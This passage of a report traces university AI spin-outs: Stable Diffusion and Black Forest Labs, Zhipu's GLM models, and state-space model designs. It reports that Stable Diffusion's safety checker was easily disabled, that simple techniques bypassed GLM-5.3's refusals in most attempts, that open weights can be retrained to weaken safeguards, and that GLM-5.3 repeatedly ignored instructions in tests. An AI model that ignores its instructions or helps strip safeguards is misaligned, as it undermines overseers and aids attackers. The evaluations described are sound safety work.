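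The record supports part of each account. Ommer was right about the method, since the latent diffusion paper appeared eight months before Stable Diffusion and did not use Stability's cluster. But in LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer himself credited the released model's extra computing power and training examples with making it one of the most powerful systems of its kind.

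Stability AI was inconsistent in crediting its collaborators. It prominently credited Rombach, Esser and the LMU group in the launch announcement. In the next announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, it thanked Hugging Face, the website that hosted the model, and the cloud company CoreWeave, but named neither LMU nor Runway. In an interview with the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, Mostaque described Stability as a "catalyst" and said that Stable Diffusion built on the work of Ommer's lab.

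Credit for Stable Diffusion mattered commercially because the model was the main evidence that Stability could deliver the open alternative to OpenAI that Mostaque had promised. Fortune (2024) reported that this promise attracted two prominent investors, Coatue and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Stability raised $101 million in October 2022 and became a billion-dollar company.

### The release of version 1.5

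A second dispute began on 20 October 2022, when Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face before Stability did. Stability called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove the model. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c announced the request on Hugging Face's behalf and added that the site did not know what agreement, if any, Runway and Stability had.

Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of research by Esser and Rombach, which was already available under an open licence, and thanked Stability for a "compute donation to retrain the original model". The developers' code page, copied on Hugging Face, also called Stability's contribution a donation.

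Stability soon withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion. Some commenters there attributed Stability's delay in releasing version 1.5 to concern about sexual images and to pressure from Anna Eshoo, a US congresswoman. Others argued that the licence on earlier versions allowed anyone to distribute modified versions.

The licence permitted this for models that someone already had lawfully, but it did not establish whether Runway had promised Stability to wait. Paying for training also does not automatically make a company the owner of the resulting weights. A written agreement could have settled both issues. LMU was in an even weaker position, with no control over the release even though one of the two lead developers was its doctoral researcher.

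### The OpenRAIL-M licence and the safety filter

The developers released Stable Diffusion under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence". They adapted the text from a licence by BigScience, an international research project that built an open language model. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, users may share the weights and sell services based on them, but they must respect a list of prohibited uses, include the same restrictions in their own terms, and give all their users a copy of the licence.

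Because of these restrictions, many programmers do not regard OpenRAIL-M as an open-source licence, which would normally allow any use. The restrictions are also hard to enforce. A copyright holder has to learn of a violation, identify the person responsible and take legal action, while the weights continue to work on that person's computer.

The technical safeguard was also weak. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, a separate piece of software that examined each picture after the model had made it. According to a copy of the model card on DeepInfra, the checker used CLIP to compare the picture with a fixed list of sexual or otherwise harmful concepts, and blocked it if the match exceeded a threshold. The model could still produce the blocked pictures. Anyone who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computer could switch the checker off, and many users quickly did.

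Rombach and colleagues had warned in their paper that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier to produce and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women. Ommer nevertheless defended open release in *Our societies needed to be prepared for synthesized images*, an interview with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. He argued that people needed to prepare for synthetic images that look real. His argument is stronger for public awareness than for protecting individual victims, who gain little from knowing that the technology exists.

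Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* that Stability removed explicit pictures from the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022. This is harder for a user to undo than a filter on finished images, though someone with enough explicit pictures can train the model further. Version 1.5 remained available.

### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

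In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, led the investigation and told Tech Policy Press that it began around September.

Most American institutions cannot legally view such material, even to confirm what it is. The researchers therefore used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that converts a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Resizing or slightly altering a picture does not prevent a match. According to the AI Incident Database, the researchers first submitted links that LAION's software had marked as probably unsafe.

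This step produced 27 matches, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The team then searched the dataset for the pictures most similar to the known ones (nearest-neighbour search). Thiel also used exact file matches and image-classification software (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked candidates that the Stanford team could not view.

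404 Media reported that the investigation found 3,226 suspected entries and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspected, but the count was probably too low, because PhotoDNA recognises only images that investigators have already catalogued and nobody could check images that had disappeared from the web. A small share can still matter, because a model may learn repeated images especially well. Each copy also harms the person it shows, whatever its effect on a model.

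Thiel's count covers the whole dataset, but Stable Diffusion was trained on only parts of it. Stability told Bloomberg that it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). That is hard to reconcile with the CompVis model card for version 1, which lists filters for size, attractiveness and watermarks in the later training stages but none for sexual content, and states that the dataset contained adult material. Stability may have meant version 2.0.

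LAION told Fortune (2023) that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and took its datasets offline. It published a cleaned version in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The new version did not change copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on the old one. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by the child-safety charity Thorn, put some of the responsibility on the sites that host such models. Runway eventually took down its page for version 1.5, but Hugging Face has an archived copy uploaded by another user, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

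Thiel argued that a dataset gathered from the entire web should have been limited to research, if anyone made it at all. His criticism also applies to how Stable Diffusion was released. The CompVis model card described the model as "intended for research purposes only", while the licence allowed commercial use and Stability promoted the model to the general public. But Stanford could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and outsiders cannot run the same check on a company's private training data.

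### The move to Black Forest Labs

Several of the latent diffusion researchers joined Stability after the release. They left in March 2024, the same month that Mostaque left after a conflict with the company's investors. In August they introduced Black Forest Labs, with headquarters in Freiburg and later also in San Francisco. Rombach became its chief executive. Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz and Esser joined him, so everyone who wrote the 2021 paper except Ommer was at the company.

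The company started with $31 million from investors led by the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. By October 2026 it had raised more than $450 million and employed about 100 people, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Its customers included Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimated its annualised revenue at $96 million in August 2025 and reported a multi-year, $140 million contract with Meta. Lazarus (2026) described it in her title as *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable*.

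Under the official British definition, Black Forest Labs would probably not count as a spin-out of LMU. The method was already public, the founders had spent time at another company, and they built a new family of models called FLUX. As with DNNresearch, the founders mainly brought experience from the university.

### Open and closed FLUX models

Black Forest Labs used different licences for different models from its first release, FLUX.1, which had three versions. Customers could use the best one, pro, only through an online service. The company published the weights of the second, dev, for non-commercial use. It released the fastest, schnell, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use without OpenRAIL-M's list of prohibited purposes.

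| Model | Year | Access and licence |
|---|---:|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 2022 | Weights; commercial use allowed, with prohibited uses |
| FLUX.1 pro | 2024 | Online service |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2024 | Weights; non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 2024 | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 2026 | Weights; the company's own FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | 2026 | Online service; companies can license the weights |

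The third generation followed a similar pattern. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) introduced a model that learns from images, video and sound together, available at first only to selected early users. When the image model came out on 2 October, gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported that open weights would follow within weeks. The weights released on 15 October were for a smaller model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion parameters.

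In December the company launched a faster model, FLUX 3.1 Image, which can produce a one-megapixel picture in three seconds. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) places it above Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in a ranking based on people's choices between pairs of images. Businesses can license the weights and adapt them to their own products, but the public cannot download them freely.

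Black Forest Labs is less open than the university project was. The 2022 Stable Diffusion release included the main model, its code and the identity of its training data. Black Forest Labs offers its best models only through a service and does not publish its training data. It already withheld its best models when it launched with $31 million, so growth does not explain the change. A need for revenue is a likelier explanation, because Stability had given its main product away and anyone could offer a competing service based on it.

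The gap in quality between the open and closed models is nevertheless fairly small. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the open model scored higher than FLUX.2 pro, a closed model the company had introduced less than a year earlier. The open model can run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, less than the first Stable Diffusion needed. People with modest hardware can therefore download a much better image generator than they could in 2022, although they know less about how the company made it.

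The company's stated safety measures address several of the problems with Stable Diffusion. In its documentation for FLUX.2 dev, released in November 2025, Black Forest Labs said it had removed known CSAM from its training data with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It also said it had trained the model to resist requests for abusive images and commissioned outside tests before release. The licence requires anyone who deploys the model to filter its output or review it manually.

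These measures come earlier in development than Stable Diffusion's removable checker. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data to confirm the filtering, and users can retrain open weights to weaken the model's resistance. Customers also influence what the public sees. In 2024, X used FLUX in its chatbot Grok, and users produced many surreal and sometimes controversial pictures.

### What the university received

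LMU and Ommer's group gained recognition, a large amount of donated computing and a model that other researchers could study. Ommer was one of three nominees for the 2024 Deutscher Zukunftspreis, a technology prize awarded by Germany's president (MCML, *Björn Ommer Nominated for Deutscher Zukunftspreis*, 2024).

There is no public sign that LMU received a comparable financial return. Its account of Stable Diffusion mentions no licence fee or shareholding, and Black Forest Labs (2025) named no university among the investors in its $300 million funding round. LMU may still have received a small stake or payment that was not made public. It had little to sell in any case, because German professors have rights in their own research software and the group had openly released its method and code.

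Germany benefited more than the university did. The founders kept a headquarters in Freiburg, and *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, an article from the government's trade and investment agency, GTAI, presents the company as an example of European excellence in AI. German public research funding thus helped to produce a company that employs people and pays taxes in Germany, though American investors own part of it.

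Ommer stayed at LMU and kept working on efficient methods. In LMU Munich's *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms*, he argued for smaller models that use less energy and do not require a technology giant's budget. His group had taken this approach with latent diffusion, but now had to continue without the co-authors most experienced in turning the method into a finished model.

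## Tsinghua University and Zhipu (Z.ai)

Zhipu develops the GLM series of language models. Its founders, most of them from Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), set up the company in June 2019 and took it public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its stock exchange filings use the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. A technology transfer company linked to Tsinghua has owned part of Zhipu since it was founded.

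### From AMiner to language models

KEG works on turning text into structured databases. In 2006 one of its members, Tang Jie, launched ArnetMiner, later renamed AMiner, a search service for academic research. Its software collects papers and researchers' web pages and matches each paper to its authors. Many Chinese scientists share a name, so the software compares co-authors, employers and topics to determine whether two papers have the same author. The result is a knowledge graph, a database of people, papers and institutions and the relationships between them.

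Tang founded Zhipu with Liu Debing, Zhang Peng, Wang Shaolan, and two other Tsinghua academics, Li Juanzi and Xu Bin. Liu became chairman and Zhang became chief executive. The company's first steady income came from knowledge-graph products. It started work on GLM only in 2020 and released a model with ten billion parameters the following year.

Professors, students and employees developed Zhipu's main technology together after the company was founded, whereas the founders of Black Forest Labs had published their method at a university in Munich before starting their company. In 2023 Zhipu also agreed to buy Beijing Lingxin Intelligent, a company associated with another Tsinghua professor, Huang Minlie. Zhipu paid RMB73 million for the 95% it did not already own.

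### How GLM learned to fill in blanks

GLM stands for General Language Model. A Tsinghua-led team, Du and colleagues, introduced its training method, autoregressive blank infilling, in 2021. GLM combined the two main language model designs of the time. Google's BERT learned to guess missing words from the text on both sides, which suited it to analysing text. OpenAI's GPT models learned to predict the next word from the words before it, which suited them to writing.

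The sentence "The lake froze early this winter" shows how it works, if each word counts as one token:

1. The software removes one or more stretches of text, here "lake" and "early this". This leaves "The ___ froze ___ winter".
2. It puts the missing stretches in random order, for example "early this" first and "lake" second.
3. The network reads the whole gapped sentence at once, so it can use the words on both sides of each gap.
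4. It predicts the missing words one at a time. It predicts "early", then "this" with "early" in view, and then a marker that ends the stretch. Finally it predicts "lake" with everything else in view.

Leaving out the end markers, the probability that the network gives to the correct answer is:

p(early | gapped text) × p(this | gapped text, early) × p(lake | gapped text, early, this)

If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.04. Training adjusts the parameters to raise this product, or in practice its logarithm, across a very large number of texts.

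Each gap takes up one position in the sentence, however many words are missing, so the network must learn how many words to fill in as well as which ones. It receives two position numbers for every missing word, one for the gap and one for the word's place inside it. When the software removes everything after the first few words, the task becomes ordinary text generation, in which the network continues from the opening.

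The large 2022 model, GLM-130B, was trained to fill in short gaps in 30% of its training text and long gaps at the end of the other 70%. Later models such as GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 dropped this method and generate text from left to right, as most competing models do, though they kept the GLM name.

### GLM-130B and the cost of training it

GLM-130B has 130 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 400 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese, between May and July 2022, using 768 Nvidia A100 chips. During training, the model's error sometimes jumped suddenly, which could ruin a run. The team reduced these jumps by shrinking the adjustments to the layer that converts tokens into numbers.

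Zhipu paid for the computing. The run took about 1.1 million chip-hours, seven times as many as training the first Stable Diffusion. At $4 per chip-hour, the price assumed for Stable Diffusion, it would have cost $4.4 million, or about RMB30 million. Zhipu's research budget for 2022 was RMB84.4 million. The same work would have taken more than 30 years on the four chips that a typical academic can use.

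Most authors gave Tsinghua as their affiliation, and a few, including Zhang Peng, gave Zhipu. Tang led the project. The two lead authors, Aohan Zeng and Xiao Liu, were Tsinghua students who did part of the work as interns at the company. A student in that position may have duties to both institutions, as did the Stanford researcher who signed a second invention agreement at Cetus. Zhipu's contracts give it ownership of what employees and some consultants develop for the company, so rights in a joint project depend on which contract covers each person's work.

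The team compressed the weights so that the model could run on four consumer graphics cards, which many other university groups could afford.

The formula 6ND gives an estimate of the training compute for GLM-130B and its successors:

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion | 0.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
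| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

The 768 chips that trained GLM-130B could in theory have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, so the estimate implies that about a quarter of their capacity went to useful work, which is plausible for a long run with interruptions.

GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion total parameters. Training it took about 22 times as much compute as training GLM-130B, mostly because it used 71 times as much text. The estimated total is still far below 10²⁶ operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models also did not reach, according to Kaplan.

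The technical reports for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 list both Zhipu and Tsinghua, so Stanford HAI's count of Tsinghua's joint projects probably includes some of Zhipu's models. The shared credit does not mean that the university could have trained these models without the company's money.

### Who owns Zhipu

The company's first list of shareholders shows its link to the university. Huakong Technology Transfer, a company that commercialised Tsinghua research, held 11.99%, and Tang personally held 21.97%. The largest shareholder was Beijing Lianpai, a partnership that Liu controls. Its other partners included Wang and Zhang Bo, a veteran Tsinghua professor of AI.

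| Shareholder | June 2019 | After the January 2026 listing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beijing Lianpai | 49.38% | 7.73% |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% | 6.10% |
| Liu, Li, Xu and Zhang Peng, directly | 6.00% | 1.25% |
| Two employee partnerships | none | 15.15% |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% | 3.53% (reported) |
| CAS Star, a venture fund | 10.67% | 1.34% |
| Nine funds financed mainly by the state | none | 16.1% |
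| Other earlier investors | none | 40.3% |
| Buyers in the share offering | none | 8.50% |

The percentages after the listing leave out about 5.6 million extra shares that the company could sell if demand was high.

The founders, Beijing Lianpai and the employee partnerships have agreed to vote together. They held 33.03% just before the listing and 30.22% after it. Liu has the most influence within the group because he controls all three partnerships and therefore about 23% of the company's votes. One of the employee partnerships includes 16 full-time interns, who write code and help pre-train models. Companies usually recruit such interns from universities, so some students may own shares in a company their professors helped found.

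Nine state-backed funds invested later. They get most of their money from the national social security fund or from local governments, including those of Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai and Shanghai's Pudong district. Each has a small stake, and together they own much less than the founders' group controls. Private investors include the delivery company Meituan, Ant Group and Tencent. A venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco also has a stake.

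Huakong's percentage stake fell by more than two-thirds, mainly through dilution, but the value of its shares rose. At HK$1,588 a share, the price of Zhipu's July 2026 offering of new stock, its 3.53% stake at the listing would be worth about HK$25 billion, or $3 billion. Chinese law bars earlier shareholders from selling for a year after a listing, so Huakong could not yet have sold these shares. Zhipu told investors that Huakong was an independent third party, and how much of the gain reaches Tsinghua depends on who owns Huakong.

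Another shareholder, Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan Technology, received 5% of Zhipu in 2021 in exchange for intellectual property rights that an appraiser had valued at RMB20.4 million. Zhiyuan is also the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute where Tang led a large-model project, so the rights probably came from there. In August 2025 Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan sold less than a third of its original shares for RMB80 million, almost four times the appraised value of all the rights.

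Zhipu therefore fits the broad definition of an academic spin-out well. It is less clear whether it meets HESA's narrow definition, because Huakong's shareholding does not prove that Tsinghua transferred protectable IP.

### Tang Jie's two positions

Tang kept positions at both the university and the company. DIGITIMES's *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* describes him as a professor and director of the Foundation Model Research Center at Tsinghua's AI institute. On the day of the listing, China Daily (2026) called him Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist and quoted his letter to staff about the coming GLM-5. However, Zhipu had told investors that its chief scientist was Zhang Bo, and it had listed Tang as a co-founder but not as a director of the company.

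Whatever Tang's exact title, running a research centre and guiding a company's models can compete for his time. He also has a conflict of interest, because his 26.8 million shares, worth about HK$43 billion at the July price, give him a very large personal stake in how his students and colleagues judge GLM. The arrangement also has advantages, since students can work on models that no ordinary laboratory could train, and the university keeps a professor who might otherwise have left, as Hinton's students did.

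### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is a start-up by a former Tsinghua student, whereas Zhipu had serving professors and a university-linked shareholder from the start. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua under Tang, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and co-wrote the original GLM paper. He and two partners founded Moonshot in 2023 with venture capital, and no public record shows a founding stake for Tsinghua or its transfer company. The main claim on the company in 2024 came from investors in Yang's earlier start-up, Recurrent AI, who began arbitration in Hong Kong over whether they had agreed to his departure.

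### Research spending and fundraising

Zhipu spends several times its revenue on research. The figures for 2025 come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and all amounts of money are in millions of RMB:

| Year | Revenue | Research spending | Research as a multiple of revenue | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 143.7 |
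| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 4.2 | 788.0 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 7.0 | 2,958.0 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4.4 | 4,718.2 |

The losses include accounting charges for rights that Zhipu had granted to investors. Excluding these charges, share-based pay and other items, the loss for 2025 was RMB3,182 million. The ratio of research spending to revenue fell that year because revenue more than doubled, but the gap between them still widened by more than RMB500 million.

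Investors have covered this gap. Zhipu raised more than RMB8.3 billion in eight rounds before the listing. It then sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each, raising about HK$4.3 billion before costs. It planned to spend 70% of the net proceeds on developing models. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) put the company's value at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion).

Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology plans placement of 19,780,000 new H shares* (2026) reported in July that Zhipu would offer the shares to professional investors for HK$31.4 billion. That is seven times what it had raised six months earlier, from about half as many shares. If all the shares sold, the stake held by the founders' voting group would fall to about 28.6%.

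Zhipu also wants a second listing, in Shanghai. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) set out RMB15 billion of projects, including RMB12 billion for new foundation models. That model budget is almost four times what Zhipu spent on all its research in 2025, and about 140 times its research spending in the year it trained GLM-130B. The announcement also proposed changing the company's English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd.

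### The US Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide listed companies with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The department said Zhipu's advanced AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no basis in fact and would not substantially affect its business.

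The company later gave investors two reasons for its confidence. It said it had not relied on any items covered by the rules since the start of 2022, and its lawyers noted that the restriction did not automatically apply to subsidiaries not on the list. The first reason seems inconsistent with GLM-130B, which ran on Nvidia chips in mid-2022. Zhipu may have meant that it rented computing power rather than buying the chips, since it depends on outside suppliers for much of its capacity.

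The decision did not stop Zhipu from releasing larger models, but it may have slowed the company down. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February 2026 and that it had raised its API price by 83% since the end of 2025. A worldwide shortage and rapid growth in customers could also explain the lack of capacity. The company also said it had adapted GLM-5 to Chinese chips, which could run the model as efficiently as leading foreign chips. This claim is about running the finished model, and foreign chips are harder to replace for training.

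### From academic licences to the MIT licence

Zhipu has become more permissive with its models as it has grown, which is the opposite of what happened after Stable Diffusion. Researchers had to apply for the weights of GLM-130B, and the licence prohibited commercial use, military use, and uses that might harm China's national security or unity. In 2023 Zhipu released a much smaller chat model, ChatGLM-6B, first for research and then for commercial users who registered. In 2024 it offered its largest GLM-4 model only through an online service.

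Zhipu changed its licensing in April 2025, when it released several models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. It used the same licence for GLM-4.5 that July and for GLM-5 in February 2026, so its largest models were available to businesses as well as researchers. None of these models is fully open, because Zhipu has not released the training data.

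Zhipu can afford to release its weights for free partly because most of its revenue (74% in 2025) comes from installing models on customers' own systems. Free weights advertise that service, and a bank or ministry may still pay for installation and support. Black Forest Labs relies more on customers who want access to its best model, so it would lose more revenue by giving that model away.

Zhipu was more cautious with GLM-5.3, the newest model in these tests. When Zhipu announced it on 14 August 2026, only trusted partners could use it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By 29 September Anthropic was describing the model as released, and in November *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, confirmed that Zhipu had published the weights.

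### Tests of GLM-5.3's cyber capability

The caution was about hacking, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them as well as help developers repair them. Zhipu emphasised repair and launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that Zhipu had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai University took part, along with several Chinese security companies, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

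GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% at its launch. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on some other security and coding tests.

Outside testers agreed that the model was unusually capable:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
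- Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 simulated attacks that each required several stages. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading closed ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.
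- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

Anthropic also examined the model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress this difference. Two government institutes and a security company support its view of the model's capability, but the evidence on safeguards comes mainly from Anthropic.

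Zhipu's own results at launch mostly measured how well GLM-5.3 finds and exploits flaws, not how well it resists misuse. Its technical reports for GLM-4 and GLM-4.5 had included scores on SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as ethics, privacy and illegal activity. A model that recognises harmful answers on such a test may still not refuse a persistent attacker, which matters more for hacking. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua professor who had sold his company to Zhipu, helped create SafetyBench with his research group. Zhipu and other developers signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

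### Whether Zhipu should have released the weights

Supporters of open weights can cite the flaws that GLM-5.3 has already found. A hospital or small software project can run the model on its own machines, more cheaply than a closed service and without sending private code to another company. Anthropic first offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That helped everyone who uses the repaired software, but organisations outside the programme could not use the model to check their own systems. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

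The case against release is that Zhipu cannot take the weights back. A company that runs a model as a service can watch for attacks, block users and strengthen its safeguards. Users who download the weights can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, as with FLUX. Better refusals would therefore have helped Zhipu less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. They would have stopped casual misuse, especially through Zhipu's own service, but not a skilled attacker with the weights.

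The risk of releasing GLM-5.3 depends largely on whether defenders can repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Many machines go without updates for months, and an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. But if another developer would soon have released an equally capable model, withholding GLM-5.3 would have given defenders only a little more time.

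Zhipu's limited first release gave its partners a head start, but Anthropic described the model as released without meaningful safeguards only about six weeks after the announcement. That is enough time to fix a web service that its owner controls, but probably not to update phones, industrial equipment and old operating systems, where some of the flaws Zhipu reported had gone unnoticed for decades.

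## Stanford and MIT: companies built on alternative model designs

Unlike Zhipu, which raised more money to build larger models, several research groups at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for designs that need less computing and founded companies based on them. Cartesia grew out of research on state-space models, Inception out of text diffusion, and Liquid AI out of liquid neural networks. Each design changes part of how a transformer works.

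### Why attention becomes expensive

In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on other tokens. The network turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with every other token's key to get a relevance score, then averages the values, giving more weight to those with high scores.

A text of N tokens therefore needs about N² scores. An article of 1,000 tokens needs a million, and a book of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion, which is 10,000 times as many scores for a text 100 times as long. Most language models compare each token only with earlier ones, which halves the number of scores, but the number still grows with the square of the text's length.

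Computation in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, N, so attention is a small share of the total in short texts. If a standard layer represents each token with d numbers, attention takes about 2N²d operations and everything else takes about 24Nd². The two are equal when N = 12d, which is about 49,000 tokens for a model with d = 4,096.

Memory can become a problem sooner. While it writes an answer, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reads them again for each new token. This stored data grows with the conversation, so each later token takes longer to generate.

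### State-space models

A state-space model replaces this growing store with a fixed set of numbers, called its state, which it updates at every token. In the form used by Mamba-2, a 2024 model, the update is:

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. γ_t and B_t control how the new input enters the state, and C_t controls what the layer reads out of it. Each token takes the same amount of computation regardless of its position, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

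The disadvantage is that a fixed-size state loses information. Suppose the state is a single number, and at each step the layer halves it and adds the new input. The inputs 8, 0, 4 produce the states 8, 4, 6, and the inputs 0, 4, 4 produce the states 0, 4, 6. Both sequences end at 6, so the layer can no longer distinguish them. A real state contains many more numbers, but it still loses information once the text is long enough.

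Engineers had used state-space models since the 1960s. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) made them practical for neural networks with a version called S4. Albert Gu and Karan Goel were doctoral students at Stanford, where Christopher Ré was a professor. Earlier work had found that performance depended heavily on the matrix that carries the model's state from one step to the next. On a test in which the model reads handwritten digits one pixel at a time, replacing a random matrix with one derived from a theory of memory raised accuracy from 60% to 98%.

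That earlier model was too slow for wide use. S4 used a rewritten form of the matrix, which let software process a whole sequence at once in training and still generate one step at a time afterwards. S4 ran up to 30 times as fast as the earlier model and used up to 400 times less memory. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a later survey, reports that S4's computation scales as N log N for a sequence of length N, compared with N² for attention.

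S4 did particularly well on long continuous signals. On speech clips of 16,000 steps, its error rate was 1.7%, half that of a specialised network. The transformers that Gu and colleagues tested failed to learn the task. On text, S4 generated tokens 60 times as fast as a standard model but predicted them slightly less well.

Text was harder because S4 applied the same rule to every input, and a sentence mixes important words with filler. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) let the update depend on the current token. In the earlier example, such a layer could keep the 8 when it reads a filler word by setting α close to 1 and γ close to 0. This change ruled out S4's shortcut for training, so Gu and Dao wrote GPU software that keeps the state in the chip's fastest memory.

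By then, Gu had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, and Tri Dao was at Princeton. Their three-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. They published the code and the trained models.

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, a paper that Gu and Dao supervised, measured the benefits and losses more closely. Processing and generating 512 tokens took about as long with Mamba-3 as with a small Llama transformer. At 16,384 tokens the transformer took seven times as long. The team also tested how well models with 1.5 billion parameters could find information in a text they had just read:

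| Test (% correct) | Transformer | Mamba-3 alone | Mamba-3 with some attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| Trivia questions (TQA) | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

Mamba-3 alone did much worse when it had to copy out a particular detail. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers beat the transformer on three of the four tests. Lahoti and colleagues predict that developers will mainly use layers like Mamba-3's in such hybrids.

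Mamba-2 could not learn to tell whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, but Mamba-3 solved this task perfectly. Mamba-2 failed because it multiplies its state by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink the state but never reverse it. Mamba-3 can rotate pairs of numbers in the state, and half a turn at each 1 brings the state back to its starting point after every second 1.

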